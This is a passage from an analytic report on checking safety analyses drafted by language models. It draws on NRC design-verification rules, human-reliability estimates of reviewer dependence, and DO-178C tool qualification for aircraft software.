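In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. It also requires the FAA to validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. This second requirement addresses the four-second problem most directly, but its effect depends on what counts as validation. An FAA engineer who only compares a manufacturer's figure with FAA guidance would approve the four-second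 figure again. JATR wanted the figures to come from scientific studies that account for surprise.

Two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in an audit, and the FAA accepted them all. But the office thought it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated unit. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quoted the office's conclusion that "much work remains". The chairs of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and its aviation subcommittee criticised the certification process in response to the audit, and the committee's chair called on the FAA to implement the new law without delay.

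The FAA published a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. An advisory group had recommended changes in 2001, and JATR had urged the FAA to speed them up, describing the existing guidance as "geriatric". The rule makes the requirements more consistent across an aircraft's systems and adds limits on hidden failures, which stay unnoticed until a second failure makes them dangerous. It should make some analyses more complete, but an assessment that complies with it can still contain a poor estimate of how pilots behave.

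The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2019, it resumed issuing all airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs itself. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In September 2025, it allowed Boeing to issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. This arrangement lets the FAA regularly see how Boeing builds its aircraft, but inspectors who confirm that an aircraft matches its design do not check whether the design's safety assessment was right.

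## Nuclear power: independent verification and the chance that a checker misses an error

Nuclear regulation, like the process for Boeing's safety assessments, relies on layers of review. American rules require a second person to check a reactor's design. Since the early 1980s, engineers have had a method for estimating how many errors a second checker will miss. The estimate depends heavily on whether the two checkers tend to miss the same things.

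### What American rules require of a check

Criterion III of Appendix B to Part 50 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) regulations requires a plant's owner to verify that the design is adequate. The people who verify it must not be the people who performed the original design, but they may work for the same organisation. *Design Control*, a booklet for new NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints the criterion in full.

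The criterion gives three examples of how to do this: reviewing the design, repeating the calculation by an alternative or simpler method, or running tests. If testing replaces the other two methods, it must include a test of a prototype "under the most adverse design conditions".

These methods catch different errors. A reviewer who checks a design against its sources can find a value that contradicts them. A second calculation can expose a conclusion that does not follow from its evidence, and if it starts from different inputs, it can also expose a fault in the source. A test can show that a shared assumption is wrong, as a simulator trial with ordinary airline crews might have done for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. But the criterion joins the methods with "or", so an owner can comply by doing only a design review, even where a test would reveal more.

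### Who designed what a model drafted

Criterion III does not mention AI. In the Idaho and Everstar trials, engineers had already done the underlying analysis, and the criterion would apply to that analysis at a plant under NRC rules. The AI draft needs a different kind of check. Lara and colleagues define verification as checking that design documents carry over information from their sources correctly and consistently. An editor verifies the draft in this sense by tracing every value to its source, not just by improving the wording.

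The criterion lists accident analysis among the things that need design control, but what it requires is less clear when a model does some of the analysis. Suppose an engineer asks a model for an accident analysis, corrects it and signs it. If the model counts as the original designer, the engineer is the independent checker and no one else is needed. If the model counts as a tool, like a spreadsheet, the engineer is the designer and somebody else must still check the work.

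The second reading is more convincing. The criterion refers to "individuals or groups", which fits people better than software. According to FindLaw, a parallel rule in Part 72, which covers the storage of spent fuel, bars anyone who was "responsible for the original design" from verifying it. A model cannot be responsible for a design in that sense, so the responsibility must lie with the engineer who adopted its work. The first reading would also let a company replace the author with a model, so that one person thinks about an accident instead of two.

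Evidence from fault trees and wrong AI advice suggests that reading a draft makes people more likely to overlook some of what it omits or gets wrong, so an engineer who edits a model's draft is a poor substitute for a reviewer who comes to the subject fresh. The engineer might still be more critical of the draft than of their own work, which is an argument for treating them as a checker.

### Complete and accurate information

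NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of the regulations, also requires whatever an applicant or licence holder submits to the regulator to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". A parallel section, in eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, covers combined licences and several other kinds of licence.

The duty applies to the information however the applicant produced it, and the text makes no exception for an applicant who reviewed a draft carefully. A leak-rate limit nearly double the real one is probably a material error, while a stray comma presumably is not. Because the information must be complete, the duty also covers omissions.

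The second part of section 50.9 is narrower. An applicant must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, and it violates this part only if it fails to report something it has identified. If an AI draft omits a hazard and no reviewer notices, the company has not broken this duty, although its application may still be incomplete under the first part. A company that looks less carefully therefore finds less that it has to report. The first part offsets this only if somebody eventually discovers the omission.

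An applicant can satisfy Criterion III or breach section 50.9 without knowing how many errors its checkers miss. Engineers can estimate that number in advance using methods from human reliability analysis, the study of how often people make mistakes and how much those mistakes add to risk.

### THERP and its data

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann presented it in a 1980 draft for the NRC, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278). The final version followed in 1983.

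*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), explains how the handbook's method works. An analyst breaks a task into steps and finds the closest match for each step in the handbook's tables, which give a probability of error. The analyst multiplies that probability by up to 10 to allow for stress and inexperience, adjusts it if failing one step affects the chance of failing another, and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the whole task can fail. A second checker enters the calculation as a "recovery", an action that catches somebody else's error.

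THERP's probabilities came from expert estimates and from data on reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing. Its precursors date from the 1950s. Kelly and Boring write that the method validates as well as or better than any other technique, but the probabilities are for tasks such as operating valves and reading gauges, not checking a language model's prose, so they are best treated as a rough scale.

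A simplified method based on THERP, called SPAR-H, shows how much working conditions matter. Its worksheet starts from an error probability of 1% for a diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, and 0.1% for an action, such as restoring the pump after it fails. Reviewing a document is more like a diagnosis. If the person has no more than two-thirds of the normal time, the analyst multiplies by 10:

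0.01 × 10 = 0.1, or 10%.

Siddique's hurried reviewer, who gets 60% of the usual time, would fall into this class. If the task is also highly complex, the analyst multiplies by another 5, and the probability becomes 50%. With three or more adverse conditions, simple multiplication could give more than 100%, so the worksheet has a correction. Where F is the product of all the multipliers,

P = 0.01F / (0.01(F − 1) + 1).

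Low experience multiplies F by another 10. For a rushed, inexperienced person on a highly complex task, F is 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 and P is about 83%. The physicians in Biro's study missed about two-thirds of the errors in their drafts, so a checker who misses only 10% is fairly good.

### How dependence weakens a second check

Suppose a draft contains 200 errors and two checkers, who each miss 10% of errors, read it in turn. The first leaves 20. The second leaves two if the checks are independent, meaning that a checker's chance of missing an error does not depend on what the author or another checker did. Otherwise, the checks are dependent to some degree.

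Criterion III requires only that the checker be a different person from whoever did the original work. This is a weaker condition than requiring their errors to be independent, because two people can overlook the same sentence for the same reason.

THERP has five levels of dependence. Kelly and Boring's course includes the formulas, in which P is the second checker's chance of missing an error when the two checks are independent.

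| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With P = 10% | Share of errors both miss | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 2.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 4.6 |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 20 |

The formula for low dependence can be rewritten as 1/20 + (19/20)P. In one case out of 20, the second checker fails because the first one did, and in the other 19 the second checker works independently and fails with probability P. At moderate dependence, the first failure causes the second in one case out of seven, and at high dependence in one out of two.

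This limits how much a better second checker can help. At high dependence, even a second checker who would miss nothing when working alone leaves ten of the 20 errors the first checker missed. Halving the second checker's own miss rate, from 10% to 5%, reduces the remaining errors only from 11 to 10.5. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate, with the miss rate still at 10%, leaves 4.6. A manager with money for one improvement should probably spend it on making the second check different from the first.

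Adding checkers helps less than people might expect. The SPAR-H worksheet's rule for a series of checkers assigns at least moderate dependence to the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence to the fourth. If the author's mistake counts as the first error, a second checker's miss is the third and a third checker's miss is the fourth. Out of 200 errors, two checkers would then leave at least 4.6 and three would leave at least 2.5, whereas three independent checkers would leave 0.2. On a document as long as Everstar's, the third checker would spend about 35 hours finding two errors.

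### Two people reading the same draft

The SPAR-H worksheet also has a table for choosing the level of dependence, based on whether the people are in the same crew, whether the two tasks happen close together in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the second person gets additional cues.

For different crews, only timing matters. Dependence is moderate if the tasks are close in time and low if they are not. For the same crew, working in the same place at about the same time, it is complete. An analyst who counted an engineering team as a crew would give no credit at all to a colleague who checks the work at the next desk the same afternoon, although Criterion III would accept that colleague. (A control-room crew acts together in a way that two document reviewers may not, so this is a harsh way to apply the table.)

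Two people from different teams who read an AI draft have low or moderate dependence according to this table, and would both miss three to five of the 200 errors. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the table was written for operators responding to events in a plant and includes no question about whether both people are reading the same misleading text.

Under THERP, a fluent draft could affect reviewers in two distinct ways. Kelly and Boring explain that a condition that only makes both people more error-prone does not create dependence. Stress, for example, creates dependence only if it changes how people's actions relate, as when operators start deferring to a supervisor. If a polished draft makes each reviewer miss 30% of the errors instead of 10%, two independent reviewers will both miss 18 of 200 errors. If the draft also leads them to skip the same claims, so that dependence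 is high, they will both miss 39.

The evidence on double checks in practice is discouraging. Skitka's two-person flight crews did no better than people flying alone, as would be expected if the two people's errors were completely dependent. In hospitals, nurses often have to double-check a drug before giving it. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) reports a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but checked independently in only 1% of administrations. The study found no significant association between mandatory double-checking and medication errors. In focus groups run by Milic and colleagues, intensive-care nurses mentioned difficulty finding a second checker, competing priorities, and complacency from routine.

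Errors that are hard for everyone to catch make reviewers' misses dependent, even if the reviewers never meet. Suppose there are 200 errors, 20 of them hard, and each of two reviewers misses 70% of the hard errors and one in 30 of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20 errors, or 10%, and they miss about ten of the same errors, close to the 11 expected at high dependence.

The level of dependence between the two readers therefore probably varies with the kind of error. It should be low for a wrong digit if both readers actually open the source, but it seems safer to assume high dependence for a hazard that the draft omits.

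Reviewers may also judge a safety argument by its presentation and not its content. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning from Tim Kelly and a standards group that this can happen when reviewers have to extract the argument from a long document, and safety arguments can run to hundreds of pages. If two reviewers did this with an AI draft, both would find very little wrong, because language models are best at presentation.

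In the SPAR-H table, when the same crew does two tasks in the same place but at different times, additional cues reduce the dependence from high to moderate. The second reviewer of a document could get such cues by starting from the source calculations, or from a hazard list written before anyone saw the draft, and reading the draft last. If that reduced dependence by one level, as in the table, the errors remaining would fall from 11 to about five, even if the reviewers were no more careful than before.

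An organisation can estimate the dependence between reviewers from the same seeded errors it uses to measure detection rates. Suppose it plants 40 errors, each of two reviewers misses eight, and five of those are the same. Independent reviewers would share 8 × 8 / 40 = 1.6 misses on average. In this example, the second reviewer missed five of the eight errors that the first missed, or 62.5%, close to the 60% the formula gives for high dependence when P is 20%. With only eight misses, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 91%. This result would be hard to reconcile with independence but would fit either moderate or high dependence.

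### A second model as the checker

A company could use a second model as the checker instead of a second person, since a model costs little and doesn't tire over a long document. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of assurance cases, a category of structured argument that includes safety cases. They turned established review criteria into logical rules, wrote prompts from the rules and had the models review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing.

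DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models produced reasonably good reviews. But the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. Newer models may well do better on both counts. The study's design is a more lasting limitation, because it scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, none of which measures the share of flaws a review catches. A review can score well on all three and still miss a flaw.

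A checking model is also less useful if it shares the drafting model's mistakes. The Idaho tool's reviewing agents ran on the same model as its writing agents, and references to boric acid still reached the human analysts. This arrangement resembles SPAR-H's "same crew". A model from another company, given the source documents, is more like a different crew with additional cues.

Two earlier trials suggest that whether a different model would catch an error again depends on the kind of error. Only one of the three systems in the Idaho comparison got the leak rate wrong, so either of the others might have caught it. But Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers were generally poor at spotting omissions in medical notes, which suggests that different models share this weakness. A better test would use drafts containing errors the models made naturally, have experts find as many as they can,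 and compare how often checkers from the drafting model's family and from another family miss each error.

The number of errors missed also depends heavily on what the human reviewer does with the AI's list of problems. Suppose that, of 200 errors, a person working alone would miss 60 (30%) and an AI checker would miss 40 (20%).

| How the person works | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No AI checker | 60 |
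| Corrects only what the AI checker flags | 40 |
| Reads the whole draft, with high dependence on the AI checker | 26 |
| Reads the whole draft independently | 12 |

Using this AI checker is better than not using it, even if the reviewer looks only at what it flags, assuming they correctly fix everything on its list. However, a company that shortens human review in this way would leave 40 errors in the draft instead of 12. The reviewer could get closer to 12 by reading the draft before opening the AI's list. This takes longer, since they will find many errors that the AI also found, but a reviewer who checks only the list cannot find the 40 errors missing from it.

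### The regulator as another reader

The regulator's staff should be the most independent readers, because they work for a different organization, read the document later and do not gain from approving it. But they mostly read what the applicant wrote, and some now use AI themselves to read it.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, NRC branch chief Nakanishi describes how staff are trying the agency's tool, SimplifAI, on requests to run existing reactors at higher power. These reviews cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 technical branches, and the NRC aims to finish each one in under 12 months. The tool uses prewritten prompts and collections of documents that staff have selected. Nakanishi promises a "human in the loop" and describes the tool as an assistant for professional judgment.

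One of its uses is to compare an application with questions that the NRC asked earlier applicants. This gives reviewers an independent list for finding missing content, but the list is limited to what past reviewers thought to ask. If an applicant's model drafted from the same archive of applications and questions, as Everstar's tool could, the draft will already cover those points. The applicant and the NRC may then both overlook a hazard that the archive doesn't include. Novel reactors are the most likely to have such hazards.

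Another use calls for more caution. A sample prompt instructs the tool to sort each technical section of an application into one of three bins, using the NRC's criteria for a graded review, and to explain each choice. Grading makes sense because some sections matter more than others. But if the bin determines how closely a person reads a section, people will read a section too lightly when the tool underrates it. Staff could limit this risk by sorting a sample of applications themselves before seeing the tool's answers.

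The NRC expects to use AI more. It now calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) says the technology strengthens the agency's review of complex applications. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, as saying that employees need to know how to validate and challenge AI output, and "when human judgment must prevail".

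Carusone said that when applicants use AI, the NRC needs to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail, and that the agency is still working out where its approach may need to change. An applicant could answer those questions about its drafting tool without testing its reviewers, so it would help if the NRC also asked about the reviewers.

### Fewer staff and more borrowed evidence

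The NRC is losing staff while it tries to work faster. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports higher attrition than normal and a White House budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. If document reviewers resemble the radiologists Dratsch tested, this loss of experience matters more when AI has helped to write the application, because the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong AI ratings.

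In October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analysis, test data and other information from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Supporters described traditional licensing as slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, and some commenters pointed out that the acceptable level of risk differs between military and civilian projects. The NRC replied that applicants must meet the same requirements as before and that nothing in the rule allows it to "forego an independent review".

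The rule could improve the evidence in some applications. Measurements from a reactor that has run are close to the third method in Criterion III, and they can expose faults that reviewers could not find by reading. But if a model drafted a safety analysis for a demonstration reactor and the Energy Department's reviewers missed an error in it, an applicant could reuse the flawed analysis at the NRC with the department's approval. An NRC reviewer may then trust it more than a new claim from a company, so the two agencies' reviews would be less independent than two separate approvals suggest. It would help to label each reused item as a measurement or an analysis, and to say whether AI helped write it.

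More changes may follow, including to the requirements for checking. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that combines 17 measures. The proposal covers quality assurance and would amend several parts of the regulations, including Part 50, which contains both Appendix B and section 50.9. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hopes the commission will review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

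One measure would define "design basis event" so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The choice of events determines which equipment has to meet stricter standards. Concentrating on realistic risks could give reviewers more time for the hazards that matter most. It would also make omissions harder to recognise, since a hazard could be missing either because an engineer judged it not credible or because nobody thought of it. A list of the hazards that engineers excluded, with their reasons, would let a reviewer tell the two apart.

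Nieh also wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism". Some of it may well be unnecessary, but extra margin also protects a plant from errors that every checker missed. If engineers calculate that a component will reach 700°C and it can withstand 900°C, an undetected error of 50 degrees does no harm. If a later revision cuts the margin to 40 degrees, the same error makes the component fail. Lara and colleagues warn inspectors that a loss of margin in a design may not be readily apparent.

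## Airborne software: when a tool's output must be checked by people

The NRC's rules do not settle whether a model that drafts an analysis counts as a designer or a tool. Standards for aircraft software cover tools in much more detail. They let a developer use a tool that nobody has shown to be reliable, as long as people check its output. They also specify what the check involves, which is much more than reading and editing.

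The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent called ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Developers may propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C have to follow it in full.

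### Five software levels

Engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for software as they can for a pump, because software fails through design mistakes rather than wear. DO-178C instead sets how much work the developer must do. The aircraft's safety assessment determines the software level from the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, which are statements the developer must show to be true, for example that the software requirements are accurate and consistent.

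| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it. Like the NRC's Criterion III, this ensures that a second person checks the work, but that person may miss the same errors as the developer. Rating a failure one step too low in the safety assessment can move software from level A to level B, which removes only two objectives but 12 of the 30 requirements for independence.

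### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification formally demonstrates that a software tool can be trusted enough for its output to be used without the usual checks. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the computer, could introduce an error, but developers usually don't qualify it because they test the compiled program anyway. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, likewise says that an automated verification tool needs qualification when a developer relies on it to meet an objective without verifying its output.

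LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out three criteria for classifying tools. These criteria and the software level determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | What the tool could do | Example | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insert an error into the airborne software | A code generator | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
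| 2 | Miss an error, when the developer also uses its result to skip other work | A program that checks code for overflows, which lets the developer drop some tests | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss an error | A program that measures how much of the code the tests exercised | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify a tool at each level. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, DO-330 is not specific to aviation. Another industry can adopt it by setting its own criteria for which level a tool needs. Nuclear regulators could therefore use it for drafting tools, but they would first have to decide what counts as verifying a safety analysis.

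*Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE International, says rapid progress has made it attractive to use language models for almost every task in engineering safety-critical systems. A model could meet any of the three criteria, depending on its task. A model that writes level A code which nobody verifies would need TQL-1. One that drafts test cases could only let an existing error through, so it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the developer also cut other work. The criteria fit a model that drafts requirements less neatly, because requirements aren't part of the software on the aircraft. But an error in a requirement usually ends up in the code, so criterion 1 is the cautious choice.

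Classifying each use separately can hide a shared mistake. If a model misreads a requirement the same way when writing both the code and the tests, the tests will pass. Where DO-178C requires independence, the person who writes code from detailed requirements should not also write the tests based on those requirements. It seems sensible to apply the same rule to models.

### Verifying requirements that a model drafted

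An invented example shows what verification involves. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If they deploy in flight, the aircraft can crash, so the software that unlocks them is level A. Suppose engineers have written two system requirements:

- The reversers may unlock only when the left and right landing-gear sensors both show that the aircraft is on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle.
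- If either sensor's signal is invalid, the reversers must stay locked.

From these, a language model drafts three software requirements:

1. Unlock the reversers when both sensors show "ground" and the levers are at idle.
2. Relock the reversers promptly when the aircraft leaves the ground.
3. Unlock the reversers when the radio altimeter reads less than 10 feet and the levers are at idle.

A reviewer who edits this draft might replace "promptly" with a number and approve the rest. They might accept the altimeter condition because it sounds reasonable, and it may be correct for another aircraft. They might also overlook invalid signals because the draft has no sentence about them.

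DO-178C has seven objectives for reviewing requirements like these, and they lead the reviewer to more of the faults.

| What the reviewer must confirm about the requirements | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| They comply with the system requirements | The third would let the reversers unlock just before touchdown |
| They are accurate and consistent | The second does not specify whether one sensor showing "air" is enough |
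| They are compatible with the computer that will run the software | The computer may not receive the altimeter's signal |
| They are verifiable | No test can decide whether relocking was "prompt" |
| They conform to the developer's standards | The wording and numbering may need correcting |
| They trace to the system requirements | The third has no source, and no software requirement covers invalid signals |
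| Their algorithms are accurate | Nothing here, because the draft contains no calculation |

At levels A and B, someone other than the developer must check compliance, accuracy, consistency and the algorithms. An engineer who adopts a model's draft is best treated as its developer, as under the NRC's rules, so a second person has to do these checks.

Tracing catches unsourced requirements and omissions, the two faults that are hardest to notice by reading. When the reviewer traces each software requirement back to its source, they find that the altimeter condition has none. If the engineer wants to keep it, DO-178C requires the team to pass it to the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment. When the reviewer traces each system requirement to the draft, the row for invalid signals is empty, which reveals the kind of omission that readers of hazard lists rarely notice.

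This works only because somebody had already written the requirement about invalid signals. If the safety assessment had missed that hazard, the trace would still look complete, with every row filled. The 737 MAX had this kind of gap because Boeing never analysed what would happen if one sensor gave false readings.

The extra checks take time. If a project has 500 software requirements, reading each for one minute takes about eight hours. Making seven one-minute judgements about each takes about 58 hours.

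### Verifying test cases

Suppose the model also drafts two test cases for the first software requirement. In one, both sensors show "ground" and the levers are at idle, so the reversers should unlock. In the other, none of these conditions is true, so the reversers should stay locked. Correct software passes both tests, but so does software in which the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", which could let a single faulty sensor unlock the reversers in flight.

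For level A software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for this requirement.

| Left sensor | Right sensor | Levers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Ground | Idle | Unlocked |
| Air | Ground | Idle | Locked |
| Ground | Air | Idle | Locked |
| Ground | Ground | Not idle | Locked |

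With n conditions joined by "and", this takes n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

A program can measure this coverage, but only for code that exists. If the programmer forgot the right sensor, the program won't report it as untested. The reviewer therefore also has to choose or check the tests against the requirement, and confirm that the expected results come from it. If the model worked out those results by reading the code, the tests could pass even if the code didn't meet the requirement. The tests also need abnormal inputs, such as an invalid signal, and for level A someone other than their author has to check them.

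DO-178C does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss. A developer must show that the reviews took place and resolved the problems they found, but a hurried reviewer can complete the same seven entries for a requirement as a careful one. This matters less for code, because running the program in a test can expose an error that every reviewer missed. A hazard analysis cannot be run, so the reviewer's detection rate matters more.

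### Why a general language model is hard to qualify

Developers could skip much of this checking if qualifying a language model were practical. The first difficulty is that qualification compares a tool with a specification of what it should do. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, points out that training produces a machine-learning model from data rather than specified requirements. Confidence in the model therefore depends heavily on adequate testing. A developer could write a specification such as "drafts correct software requirements from any system description", but no set of tests could cover every system description.

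The model also changes. When a qualified tool or the environment it is used in changes, the FAA expects developers to analyse the effects, and they may have to verify or qualify the tool again. Critical Systems Labs expects machine-learning software to be updated every few months or even weeks instead of every few years. A developer who uses a model over the internet may not control when the supplier changes it. Even when the model stays the same, its output can vary, because language models usually choose words partly at random.

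FAS's *FTP1009*, an explanatory paper from an aviation software forum, says that at the stricter levels, TQL-1 to TQL-4, tools used to develop or verify another tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the software that selected the training data and ran the training. The FAA can also ask for the tool's qualification data, and companies that sell general models have little reason to compile such records for a small number of aircraft developers.

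A long record of good drafts is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model makes no errors in n tests, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 3,000 tests, p is about one in 1,000. If a person takes ten minutes to check each output, the testing takes 500 hours. The results also provide little evidence about kinds of input that were not tested, and a new version of the model may need the same work again.

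### The case for narrow uses

These difficulties are much smaller for a fixed model with a narrow job. Suppose a developer keeps one version of a model on its own computers, turns off random word choice, and uses it only to flag software requirements that lack a link to a relevant system requirement. The developer can specify this task quite precisely, generate thousands of test cases by deleting or swapping known links, and use a program to score the answers.

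If people still carried out the other required checks, the model would fall under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5. According to FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), this level does not require a separate tool qualification plan, as the four stricter levels do. The developer mainly has to define what the tool must do and show that it does so where the developer uses it. How many missing links the model may overlook is still an open question, because a conventional program for this task should find every case it was designed to find.

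Other industries have similar proposals. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High-Risk AI Applications* argues that developers can already use the car safety standard ISO 26262 and the general safety standard IEC 61508 to establish confidence in AI development tools. Validas sells tool qualification, so it has an interest in that conclusion. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to a European railway software standard addresses AI in support tools and covers reproducibility and version control. Both would be easier to provide for a fixed model than for a service that changes without notice.

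Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, suggests using AI tools throughout car software development, from design and code to tests and reviews. He would classify every tool and check AI-generated work with conventional methods, such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and code coverage. Developers would then place much of their trust in established tools instead of the language model. This argument is strong for code, although coverage cannot reveal missing code, but weaker for hazard analysis, which has no equivalent of a static analyser.

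### Where the newer standards stand

The newer standards do not yet resolve this for aviation, because most concern AI built into aircraft or air traffic systems. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, and SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting TS 22440, which applies to many industries.

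| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | AI built into the product | AI used to write the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Published, but a plan and not a set of requirements | Yes, its main subject | No method for qualifying a drafting tool |
| EASA proposal | Proposed in November 2025 | Yes | EASA treats tools as a separate strand of work |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication planned for the end of December | Yes | No |
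| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Yes | Yes |

EASA's proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" separately from this rulemaking. In June 2026, EASA also published a draft concept paper, which it describes as extending its technical guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations where no person may be present (EASA, 2026).

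EASA (2026) made its clearest statement about tools in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It applied the DO-178C principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if people or other means fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA also warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

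The scope of the exemption depends on what regulators accept as full and independent verification. If they accept a second engineer's signature on an edited draft, the exemption would cover almost any AI-drafted document. If they require something like the traces and tests for the thrust reversers, many current reviews would fall short. The paper does not define the phrase, but it suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic, which is a reasonable start.

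SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) would not cover level A software even if the AI were part of the aircraft, because the first edition covers only level C and below. It also covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The draft leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE's working group is covering in a separate report with the same target date.

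TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the only one of the four whose stated scope clearly includes AI that helps write the evidence. It covers the use of AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions as well as AI inside those functions. ISO/IEC's technical report of the same title (2024) already included AI used in design and development. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to an annex in the TS 22440 draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools. But DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the guidance part of TS 22440 as a companion to existing safety standards, so developers of aircraft software who follow DO-178C would still need to meet DO-178C's objectives.

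### Qualifying the whole workflow

Siddique thinks the annex addresses the wrong problem. He says it treats an AI output as either correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors. Under that approach, a plausible hazard list with gaps is not a malfunction, but his model predicts that reading it makes the reviewer less likely to find the missing hazards. He therefore proposes qualifying the workflow, which includes the tool, the people who use it and the order in which they work.

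He suggests three questions for an independent assessor. Did people analyse the system before or after seeing the AI's draft? If they read the draft first, is there evidence that the AI is capable enough that this doesn't lower quality? Which of the AI's claims did people change only editorially? Organisations could answer the first and third now by keeping dated copies of each person's notes and each draft. The second is harder because nobody has measured the values in Siddique's formula among safety engineers.

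DO-178C takes some account of the workflow, since the same tool can need TQL-5 on one project and TQL-4 on another, depending on what other work the developer drops. However, the standard does not include a test of the reviewers.

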